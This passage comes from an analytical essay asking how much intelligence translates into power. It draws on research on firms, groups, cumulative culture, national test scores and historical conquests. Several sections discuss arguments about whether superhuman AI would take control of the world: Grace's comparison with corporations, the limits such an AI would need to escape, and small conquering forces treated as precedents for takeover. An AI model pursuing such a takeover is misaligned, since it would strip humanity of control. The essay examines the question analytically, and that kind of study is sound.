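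The closest evidence on ability comes from Besley and colleagues, who also studied unexpected changes of leader. They found that growth tended to fall when a less educated leader replaced a more educated one, and to rise when the opposite happened. This is consistent with a benefit from intelligence, but education also reflects family background, training and contacts, and better-educated leaders may have had different ideas about economic policy.

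These studies could also understate how much ability matters. They mostly compare leaders with their successors, who were usually selected in a similar way. As Berry and Fowler point out, if only good candidates are elected or hired, leaders will all perform about equally well, even if a person picked at random would do far worse.

Swedish data may allow a more direct test. Some of the chief executives whose army test scores Adams and colleagues studied have presumably died or fallen seriously ill while in the job. If a chief executive's value comes from his intelligence, firms should have suffered more when the man they lost had a higher score.

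## Firms and teams compared with individuals

Losing a chief executive usually changes a firm's results only modestly, but firms that make the same product can differ greatly in how efficiently they make it. Economists measure this efficiency with total factor productivity, which is how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, machinery and materials combined.

### How much factories differ

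*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a research review, reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one.

Newer American figures compare less extreme plants, at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity. In 2021, the more productive plant made about 1.7 times as much from the same combined inputs and 2.6 times as much per hour of work (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024). In 1987 the ratios were 1.6 and 2.3. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Dispersion in Dispersion*, found that a plant's size, age and location explain only a fraction of these differences.

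The typical programmer in the faster half of a group finishes a small job in about half the time that the typical programmer in the slower half takes, so factories differ in efficiency only about as much as programmers do. Organisations differ far more in size. One company can employ a million people, but nobody can work a million times as many hours as anyone else.

The productivity figures are rough. Researchers usually know a plant's sales but not how many items it made, so a plant that can charge more looks more efficient. Correcting for this tends to make the differences larger, because efficient plants often charge less. Syverson calls productivity partly "a measure of our ignorance" because it also includes anything researchers fail to measure, such as a more skilled workforce.

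A productive plant tends to stay productive, but its lead shrinks. Syverson reports that roughly 60% to 80% of a plant's lead remains a year later. If 70% remained each year, a plant that was 40% above its industry's average would be about 6% above it after five years. Some of that decline may come from errors in a single year's figures, but the lead doesn't appear to widen over time.

However, the gap at the very top has grown. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 1997 and 2016, the productivity of plants at the 99th percentile rose by about half relative to that of plants at the 90th. The plants at the top may have changed during that time.

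### Teaching factories to manage

Better management explains part of the difference. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed 32,000 American plants about practices such as setting targets and tracking results. Differences in these practices accounted for about a fifth of the variation in productivity among the plants, as much as research spending did and twice as much as information technology. A survey can't establish that better management caused the higher productivity, because successful plants may have more time to organise themselves.

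Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?*, tested this in an experiment that began in 2008 with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. The firms were large by Indian standards, with about 270 employees each. Most of the plants recorded quality defects, but fewer than a third checked the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a system for acting on them. Checking and mending faulty cloth took up 19% of the workforce, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*.

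The researchers chose 11 of the firms at random to receive five months of free help from management consultants. The other six received one month, in which the consultants only diagnosed problems and made recommendations. The consultants promoted 38 ordinary practices, such as daily meetings about defects, regular maintenance and keeping the factory floor tidy.

Within a year, productivity in the plants that received the full programme rose by about 17% compared with the others. The researchers estimate that this raised annual profits by about $325,000 per plant, roughly doubling them. The owners had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they had not heard of them or did not believe they would be profitable.

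The gain is large for five months' work but small compared with the differences between Indian factories. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 90th would take about ten such gains, compounded.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants in 2017 for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018). Plants with the full programme had increased the share of the practices they used from 25% to 60%, but it had since fallen to 46%. In the comparison plants, the share had risen from 28% to 40% and then fallen to 32%. Output per worker was still 35% higher in the firms that had received the full programme, although the researchers had to estimate this from limited data. Plants were more likely to drop a practice when their manager left or the firm's directors were busy.

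The practices spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms. Badly managed firms stayed in business because better firms were short of managers' time and found it hard to expand and take their customers. One firm that had received the full programme was closing in 2017, but only because its owner had died with no close male relatives to take over.

### Do the best firms take over?

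In theory, a small lead in efficiency can bring a much larger share of the market. Suppose each firm passes its lower costs on to customers. In a standard model, a firm that is z times as productive as a rival then has

z^(η − 1)

times the rival's sales, where η measures how readily customers switch to a cheaper product. A firm that is 10% more productive sells 21% more if η is 3, but 2.6 times as much if η is 11. Anything that helps customers compare prices, such as the internet, therefore gives the best firms a larger share without making them any better.

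Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that something like this has happened in the United States since 1982. They measured the share of each industry's sales that went to its four largest firms.

| Sector | Average share of the four largest firms | Average rise every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 43% | 1.0 percentage points |
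| Utilities and transport | 33% | 1.1 points |
| Finance | 28% | 1.8 points |
| Wholesale trade | 25% | 0.8 points |
| Retail trade | 22% | 2.3 points |
| Services | 14% | 0.8 points |

Concentration has risen, but slowly. Even in retail, where it rose fastest, the top four firms would take about 60 years at that pace to go from 22% of sales to half. Autor and colleagues also found that leading firms had become more specialised. In 1982 the largest firm in an industry was active in 13 other industries on average, but by 2012 it was active in fewer than nine. Amazon, which has expanded into one business after another, is an exception.

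Weaker enforcement of competition law could also have let big firms grow. Autor and colleagues doubt this is the main reason, because concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators were stricter, and because productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated.

Other evidence suggests that many leads are brief. Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *Looking under the hood of the labour share decline*, studied American factories that paid an unusually small share of their income in wages, as superstar firms typically do. On average, the wage share at these factories had fallen by 18 percentage points over the previous five years, and it rose by more than 15 points over the next five. The factories also charged 21% more than others for similar products, so they probably owed much of their success to popular products rather than efficiency. Nokia's share of its industry's output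 quadrupled around 2000, then collapsed when Apple and Samsung overtook it.

These results concern single factories, and a company can keep its lead even if some of its factories fall behind. But companies lose the lead too. ARF's *Key elements of long term market leadership*, a summary for the advertising industry, covers 125 product categories tracked between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leading brands lost first place within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product, which works out at a 1% to 6% chance each year. Brands that lost the lead very rarely regained it.

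Many of the largest manufacturers are nevertheless very old. *Superstar Firms through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the top American manufacturers of the 1910s, 1950s and 2010s were founded around 1900, despite a lot of turnover among them. No single founding period dominated retail and wholesale in this way. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, an OECD paper, found that leading firms in 15 European countries were about as easy to challenge in 2019 as in 2000, with a few signs that challenging them had become harder.

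Better firms may also be growing more slowly than they once did. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) found that when an American firm becomes more productive, it now hires fewer extra people than it would have in earlier decades. For young technology firms after 2000, Decker and colleagues (2018) estimated that this response was only half to two thirds of its 1990s peak.

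Being more efficient than its rivals helps a firm survive and grow, but it rarely gives the firm control of a whole industry and almost never of several. Market leaders also regularly lose their position to challengers with far less money, which counts against the claim that advantages compound, at least in business.

### One brilliant employee or a better organisation

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 employees who each produce one unit of work a day. If one of them doubles their output, the total rises by 0.01%, to 10,001 units. If better management makes everyone 20% more productive, the total rises to 12,000. One employee would have to produce 2,001 units a day to raise the total by the same amount.

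Grace makes a similar point about the Manhattan Project, which needed about a hundred thousand people for several years to build the atomic bomb. She points out that John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, joined the project without drastically reducing the work it took. She thinks it plausible that certain people saved the project from taking twice as much work, but that they were mostly the ones running it.

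One person can matter far more when everybody else depends on them. Suppose all 10,000 employees of a company spend a third of their day waiting for one engineer to approve their designs. If she works twice as fast, they wait half as long for each approval, and the company's output rises by 20%. But hiring a second engineer might have the same effect, so much of her importance comes from a badly designed process.

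An idea that everyone can use has a similar effect. In Mumbai, a team of at most six consultants raised productivity by 17%. For a firm of 270 people, that is like adding about 45 workers and their machines. The consultants mostly passed on what factories elsewhere already did, so they did not have to be cleverer than the owners. They gained no control over the firms, whose owners kept the profits and were free to abandon the advice.

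### Is there such a thing as a clever group?

A large organisation can produce more than an individual can, but it may not think any better. In 2010, the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues reported an experiment in which 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of their two studies, a single factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, much as general intelligence does for individuals.

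This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of the group's members or to that of its cleverest member. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and when members shared the talking more evenly. If this is right, a manager could build a clever group without hiring especially clever people.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Turn-taking and the number of women in the group, which had also seemed to help in 2010, made no clear difference. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis (2016) found no general factor among groups that communicated by computer.

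In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than how skilled they were. But a review by Luke Rowe and colleagues that year found that about 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relationships they tested.

These experiments can also understate the value of ability. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points among individuals, but the average IQ of randomly chosen groups of three has a standard deviation of only 8.7. The correlation will therefore be weaker for groups, even if each point helps a group as much as it helps an individual. In an older review of team studies, Dennis Devine and Jennifer Philips (2001) found a correlation of about 0.29 between members' average ability and team performance. Ability probably matters more than the 2010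 experiment suggested, but nobody has established how much more.

### When groups beat their best member

A group may also be able to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle, in which four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. The students had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is the vowel and the odd number. Of the students working alone, 9% got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

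Only about 40% of groups would have included someone who could solve the puzzle alone, so the discussion must have helped some groups find an answer that no member would have reached without it. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) found something similar with code-breaking puzzles. Groups of three or more did better than the best of the same number of people working separately, while pairs only matched the better of two.

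In both cases, people can easily recognise the right answer once somebody explains it. When they can't recognise it, a group may make a mistake by following a member it trusts, as the thousands who played chess against Kasparov online did on the 54th move.

Forecasters face this problem because nobody can check a forecast when it is made. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and wars. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the winning project, randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to work in online teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the teams were on average 23% more accurate.

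Each year the project also put roughly the most accurate 2% of forecasters into teams together. These "superforecasters" became about 50% more accurate when they joined these teams. Some of that gain may have come from trying harder, since they knew the researchers had picked them out.

Averaging many forecasts also improves accuracy, but with a limit. If each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

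σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between people's forecasting errors (ρ) is 0.5, averaging ten people's forecasts makes the typical error 26% smaller, while averaging a million makes it only 29% smaller. The remaining error comes from mistakes everybody shares, such as trusting the same wrong newspaper report. A single forecaster whose typical error was a third smaller than everyone else's would therefore be more accurate than the average of the million.

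### One person with AI against two without

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that tested whether AI can replace a teammate. In the experiment, 776 employees developed ideas for new products, either alone or in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. The researchers chose at random who could use an AI model.

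Experts then rated the proposals. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored an average of 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Pairs with AI were also more likely to produce one of the very best proposals. Individuals with AI spent about 16% less time on the task.

Without AI, the researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and the commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals, so AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought.

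The experiment doesn't show that one person with AI can replace a company. The participants spent a day writing proposals, and nobody had to make or sell the products. The proposals written with AI were also much longer, which may have impressed the judges. But the experiment took place in 2024, and AI models have improved a lot since then.

### Why haven't corporations taken over?

To test the argument that superhuman AI would take control of the world, Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals because it pays to do so. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that humanity would want, and one that pursues only revenue may profit for a while before doing serious harm. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's abilities. The argument therefore implies that they should gradually take control from people.

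They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end human control. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

One reply is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and a plan that would kill everyone would kill them too. This does restrain companies, but employees have often gone along with plans that harmed other people. The restraint is strongest when the staff would suffer too.

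Corporations may also not be intelligent enough in the relevant sense. Grace herself gives an example in a footnote. If several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then society can't solve one either. The first machine that can would surpass every company and university at this task while being only slightly better than the best human.

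The puzzle experiments suggest that this is a little too strict, since groups sometimes solve problems that no member can solve alone. But hiring more people raises the intelligence of a firm's smartest member very slowly. The smartest of 10,000 people chosen at random would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the smartest of a million about 4.9. In Bostrom's terms, a corporation is at most a collective superintelligence, with little quality superintelligence.

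Finally, corporations coordinate badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. If head office can't get its own plants to follow the same practices, it would struggle to carry out a secret plan to seize power. Departments also compete for budgets, and managers may care more about their next promotion than about the company's goals.

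Grace answers that if these are the reasons, the argument about AI needs to mention them. That seems right. Having its own goals and being more capable than any individual is evidently not enough for something to take over. Someone who expects AI to take over also has to claim that it would be free of the limits that hold corporations back. The comparison with corporations does not settle whether AI would be free of those limits.

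### Companies that did gain political power

Some companies have come much closer to taking control than this argument suggests. The English East India Company ruled much of India. In Honduras, the exiled former president Manuel Bonilla returned to power in 1911 after an invasion that the banana trader Samuel Zemurray had helped pay for. Bonilla's government then gave Zemurray's company land and tax exemptions.

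Zemurray overtook rivals who started with more. He came to the United States as a poor teenager and began by selling bananas that were too ripe for other traders. In 1930 he sold his company to a much larger competitor, United Fruit, for shares, and within a few years he had taken control of United Fruit. He clearly had unusual judgement, but he was also unusually willing to use force, and he chose a country with a weak government.

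United Fruit later lobbied the American government to act against Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, who was taking over land that the company owned but did not farm. In 1954 the CIA organised a coup that removed him. Historians disagree about how much the lobbying mattered, since American officials also feared communism. The company did not control the American government. Within days of the coup, the Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, and the company eventually had to give up part of its business.

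Strong governments have usually won when they confronted companies directly. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which had once refined about 90% of the country's oil. In 2020 China stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares worth more than $30 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators shortly before. The power a company gets from property and contracts is largely granted, because it depends on courts and police that the company doesn't control.

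Companies more often use political influence to protect the position they already have. *Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that large firms with political connections tend to stay among the largest even though they perform no better than their competitors, and possibly worse. The effect is strongest in countries that keep rivals out with tariffs, quotas and limits on foreign investment. In more open economies, connections no longer protect these firms, and competitors eventually displace them.

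## Societies: shared knowledge and average ability

Even the largest companies depend on the society around them for skilled workers, technology and courts. A society may be powerful because its members are clever or because they have inherited a lot of knowledge, and writers who compare humans with other animals disagree about which matters more.

### The argument from apes

Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells human history as a story. Five million years ago, predators had claws, their prey had shells, horns or poison, and no species was winning. Then an animal appeared with soft fingers and no weapons, and its descendants walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky argues that advantages such as guns and money came from intelligence, because people invented both. This is his answer to people who often object that intelligence is no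 match for a gun, or ask where a clever machine would get money.

Yudkowsky defends the argument in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that people with very high IQs don't gain exceptional power, and that most human intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in brains. Yudkowsky replies that a chimpanzee could use the same reasoning to argue that no human will ever reach the Moon, since the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

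He also explains why people should differ so little from one another. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them. Only about one person in 1,000 has all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Einstein must therefore have had much the same mental machinery as everyone else, because complex abilities have to be nearly universal within a species, although one species can have abilities that another lacks entirely.

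The argument's weakness is that it has only one example, humans. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but they do not control leopards and are sometimes killed by them, as the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out. More intelligence therefore does not reliably bring control. The essay suggests that humans crossed a threshold that no other animal has reached, and that nobody knows whether there is another one above us.

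Most of the growth in human power happened without any matching growth in brains. Our species is about 300,000 years old but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, and brains have hardly changed since. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, considers the comparison with chimpanzees deceptive partly because the gap in power opened so recently, and as much through culture as through biology. This slightly understates the power of hunter-gatherers, who had already reached every continent except Antarctica.

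### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace therefore rejects the premise that human power comes from individual intelligence. Bob, her average American, can do more than Alice, her Stone Age genius, because he lives after thousands of generations of other people's discoveries. Without this inheritance, Grace writes, human intelligence achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". Bob also has better ways to coordinate, such as banks and instant messages, whereas Alice's people might occasionally meet other tribes to trade.

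Being cleverer than other people doesn't give someone better technology today. A person twice as smart as everybody else would still use the same phones and hospitals. They might earn more, but the money would only buy them a larger share of what society already makes.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed this idea into a theory of cumulative culture. People copy useful techniques, occasionally improve them and pass them on, until the techniques are more complex than anyone could have invented alone. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that our ancestors used the 56 billion neurons they gained over about two million years mainly to learn from others. They also point out that calculus and the telephone were each invented independently by several people, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already circulating. Barak and Edelman likewise think Newton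 achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later, not because he was smarter.

One of Henrich's examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in central Australia in 1861, in a region where the Yandruwandha people lived well. Like the Yandruwandha, the explorers ate a fern called nardoo, but they apparently skipped some of the steps that make it safe. They grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

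Burke and Wills had human brains but lacked the right knowledge, whereas an ape raised in a human home is surrounded by human knowledge but lacks a human brain. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki like a daughter, and she learned to say about four words. An ape's mouth is badly suited to speech, but no ape has picked up a human culture in other ways either.

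| | Without the relevant culture | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Starves where others live well | Can order drinks from across the oceans |
| Chimpanzee | Cracks nuts and fishes for termites | Learns a few words |

Great power appears only where a human brain is combined with a large stock of knowledge. If the two multiply, like the tasks in Kremer's O-ring model, nobody can say what share of human power comes from each, any more than they can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Grace and Yudkowsky are then both right, she that a human brain achieves little alone and he that no amount of culture makes up for not having one.

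### How different are young children and apes?

A more careful comparison tests humans before they have absorbed much culture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tests included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tests included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

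| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% correct | 74% correct |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33–36% |

The children were ahead only on the skills that help a child learn from other people. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the skills for learning from others develop first and make the rest of human thinking possible.

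The social tests may have favoured the children, since the experimenter was always human. The physical tests may also be too crude to show real differences. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Tests that barely separate chimpanzees from ravens might also miss an advantage in children's physical reasoning. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* reports that some other studies have found such an advantage.

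Henrich also cites tasks on which chimpanzees beat adult humans. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, describes one in which digits flash briefly on a screen and a trained chimpanzee often remembers their order better than people do. But the chimpanzee had practised far more, and later experiments found that people who practised could match it.

A better test of cumulative culture is whether animals build on each other's solutions. National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* describes an experiment in which Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage was harder than the last, required the solution to the one before and gave a better reward. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the third stage within two and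 a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchin did in 53 hours. The children taught and copied each other and sometimes gave away stickers they had won, and the children who received the most help got furthest.

### Do larger groups keep more skills?

If power comes from shared knowledge, it should depend on how many people share that knowledge. A larger population has more people who might improve a technique, and is less likely to lose a technique because its only expert dies.

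Laboratory experiments partly support this. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 men design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game where they could copy one another. Larger groups were more likely to improve the simple arrowhead and less likely to lose the ability to make the complicated net. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) had ten "generations" of students pass on a photo-editing task. Skill improved steadily across generations when students could learn from five members of the previous generation, but not when they could learn from only one.

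However, Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) found the opposite with paper planes. The planes flew further over the generations when each person could study one earlier maker's plane, but not when they could study two or four. The extra planes may have been too much to remember, so people failed to pick out the best one. A larger group helps only if its members can recognise good ideas and copy them accurately.

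Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that too much contact can also do harm. If everybody copies the first solution that works, nobody develops alternatives that start out worse but could end up better. Their example is electric cars, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 but almost vanished after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908.

### What the Tasmanians lost

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in the island's older layers, but hardly any from the past 3,500 years.

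In 2004 Henrich proposed that the population was too small to keep its more difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary with a spread of β, and occasionally one is better than the original. With N people, average skill changes each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore declines if the population is smaller than

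e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is 7 times β, a group needs about 600 people to keep the skill. If the skill is harder to copy and α is 9 times β, the group needs about 4,600 people, slightly more than Tasmania may have had. In the model, a society can lose technology without its people becoming any less intelligent.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that Tasmanians may have had little use for the missing tools. Hunter-gatherers generally make more elaborate tools where food is scarce or unreliable, and seals and shellfish may have been a better source of energy than fish. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more broadly that records of hunter-gatherers show no consistent link between population and technology, and that estimates of ancient populations are too poor to test the theory. Henrich and others replied that such studies often count the members of one ethnic group instead of everyone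 who exchanges ideas.

According to Harvard Magazine (2023), Henrich cites studies of traditional tools on Pacific islands as evidence that larger and better-connected populations build up know-how faster. In one of these studies, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools in ten island societies. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, and Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Hawaii therefore had only five and a half times as many kinds of tool with 250 times the population. Ten societies is a small sample, and large islands may differ from small ones in other ways. But the result fits the model better than Tasmania alone can, including in how slowly the number of tools rises with population.

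American patents show a similar pattern. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a study covering 1880 to 1940 in which counties with more people produced more patents per person, especially if the residents had varied backgrounds. People with the same surname also patented more in more diverse counties. Inventive people may choose to move to such places, so the researchers used immigration that depended on famines and new railways to test whether the place itself had an effect.

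### A small change in minds, a large change in power

None of this explains why other animals lack cumulative culture. They may be missing an ability that requires a better brain. If so, a modest improvement in brains could still have caused an enormous increase in power.

Copying shows how this could happen. If each learner copies a technique correctly with probability p and then teaches the next, the technique lasts on average for

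1 / (1 − p)

people. At 90% accuracy it lasts for 10 people, at 95% for 20 and at 99% for 100. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an online essay on how suddenly AI might improve, uses the doubling from 90% to 95% to argue that culture becomes much more useful once a species copies well enough. Once a technique lasts long enough for someone to improve it before it disappears, knowledge can start to accumulate.

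The essay replies to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks simple changes might have given chimpanzees much more culture. He thinks evolution never favoured those changes because an individual gains little from passing on knowledge, however much the group benefits. The essay considers three reasons why other animals have so little culture, and gives a rough probability that each matters most. Culture may be of little use to animals without other mental skills (40%), natural selection may not have favoured it (45%), or it may be too complex to evolve without those other skills (15%). These probabilities are guesses, but under any of the three explanations, the change that led to human power could have been much smaller than the power it produced.

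Yudkowsky offers the growth of human brains as further evidence. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so he infers that extra brain tissue must have become increasingly valuable to our ancestors. But the extra tissue would also have become more valuable if they used it mainly to learn from each other, as Henrich believes. And natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving children, whether or not those traits bring more control over the world.

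The genetic change may have been even smaller. Clarke and Heyes (2016) are sympathetic to Henrich's general view in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, and Cecilia Heyes has since argued that children even learn how to imitate from the people around them. If she is right, much of the difference between human and ape minds would be cultural.

So Yudkowsky may be right that a small difference in minds made humans dominant, even if Grace is right that no individual human is powerful alone. But the same mechanism is much weaker evidence about what happens when one human is a little cleverer than another, because both already have cumulative culture.

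### Are countries with higher scores richer?

The economist Garett Jones, who added "foolproof" jobs to the O-ring model, thinks intelligence works mainly through groups in modern economies too. In *Hive Mind* (2015), he argues that a country's average test score matters about six times as much for its income as a person's own score matters for theirs. An extra IQ point goes with roughly 1% more pay for an individual, while an extra point in the national average goes with roughly 6% more income per person. At those rates, 15 extra points would go with 16% more pay for an individual and 2.4 times the income per person for a country.

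Patel supports the same conclusion by comparing correlations, but this is a weaker argument than Jones's comparison. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual results because luck cancels out across millions of people, and this would happen even if clever people did nothing for their neighbours. Averaging would not by itself turn the 1% in Jones's comparison into 6%.

Jones proposes several ways in which other people's ability could make someone richer:

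- **Saving.** People with higher scores tend to be more patient and save more. Their savings pay for machines that make other workers more productive.
- **Cooperation.** Jones collected experiments from 1959 to 2003 in which pairs of American students each gained by cheating but did better if neither cheated. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percentage points more often at universities where the average admission test score was 100 points higher.
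- **Voting.** One well-informed voter changes almost nothing, but an electorate of them may choose better economic policies.
- **Teams.** In O-ring jobs, a careful worker produces far more among careful colleagues.

The experiments on cooperation are the best evidence for any of these mechanisms. Universities with higher test scores also differ in other ways, but Eugenio Proto and colleagues (2019) found a similar result when they sorted people into groups by test score. The groups cooperated about equally at first, but over repeated games the high-scoring groups learned to cooperate much more, mainly where cheating brought a quick gain and a later loss. This supports the mechanism, but a laboratory game can't show how much it adds to a country's income.

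### How good is the evidence on nations?

Most studies of national IQ rely on figures that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen began publishing in 2002. Their first list covered 185 countries, but they had test results for only 81 and guessed the rest from the results of neighbouring countries. Some of the results came from small or unsuitable samples. The figure for Equatorial Guinea, for example, came from children at a home in Spain for the developmentally disabled.

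Random errors would make the link between scores and wealth look weaker than it is, but errors that lower the scores of poor countries make it look stronger. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average IQ of about 80, compared with Lynn's figure of below 70. They concluded that Lynn had left out many suitable samples with higher scores. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing in Africa as in Europe.

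Wealth also raises scores, so at least part of the link between national wealth and average scores must run in that direction. In a review of studies covering more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) found that each additional year of schooling raised IQ by one to five points. If those gains add up, six more years of school might add 6 to 30 points. Average scores in many rich countries also rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, as people became healthier and better educated.

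The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used international school tests in mathematics and science instead of IQ figures. Across 50 countries between 1960 and 2000, those that scored one student-level SD higher had income growth about 2 percentage points faster each year, on average. Over 40 years, that would make a country about 2.2 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, so Jones's contrast with individual pay does not depend on Lynn's data.

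Hanushek and Woessmann also looked at immigrants in the United States. Those from countries with high test scores earned more if they had gone to school in their home country, but not if they had gone to school in America. This suggests that good schools teach skills that employers pay for. It doesn't show that those skills caused whole countries to grow, and students took many of the tests late in the period of growth that the scores are supposed to explain. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) found that the same scores were much worse at predicting growth in the years that followed.

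Institutions can also outweigh any plausible difference in ability. North and South Koreans were one people until 1945, and South Koreans now earn more than twenty times as much as North Koreans. Jones's factor of six is therefore best treated as an upper estimate. Given the experiments on cooperation, higher ability probably brings some benefit to other people, but nobody has measured that benefit reliably for a whole country.

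### If the group gets most of the benefit

If Jones's figures were exactly right, and one person earning the average income of $50,000 in a country of 10 million people gained 10 IQ points, that person would earn about $5,000 more a year. The national average IQ would rise by a millionth of a point, which would add about $30,000 to the country's total annual income. The other $25,000 would go to everybody else, at about a quarter of a cent each.

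Studies of individual pay would then miss five sixths of the effect of ability, just as they miss most of the value that innovators create. The missing part would give the clever person no extra power, because nobody can refuse to cooperate with a whole country until it pays back its quarter-cents. But a government can collect some of the gain through taxes and spend it on roads or an army, so ability that is worth little to its owner could still matter a lot in a contest between states.

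People can get more of this benefit by moving to a richer country. The economist Michael Clemens and colleagues compared migrants in the United States with workers of the same nationality, age and education who had stayed in their poor home countries. The migrants typically earned several times as much, even after allowing for the possibility that abler people emigrate. By comparison, Jones estimates that one SD of extra intelligence would raise pay by only 16%.

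Countries can also import knowledge. After 1868, Japan's new government sent students abroad, hired thousands of foreign experts and copied Western factories, schools and armed forces. In 1905, less than 40 years later, Japan defeated Russia, a far larger country that had once been stronger. The Japanese had presumably not become much cleverer in that time.

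## Conquests by small forces

Japan had decades to copy foreign weapons and methods, but the Aztec capital fell just over two years after Hernán Cortés landed, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor a day after reaching the town where they met. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) treats such conquests as evidence that a small group with a modest advantage can sometimes take control of millions of people. He was answering the view, which he had heard from Grace (then his colleague at AI Impacts) and others, that anyone who wants to take over the world must first become stronger than the rest of it combined.

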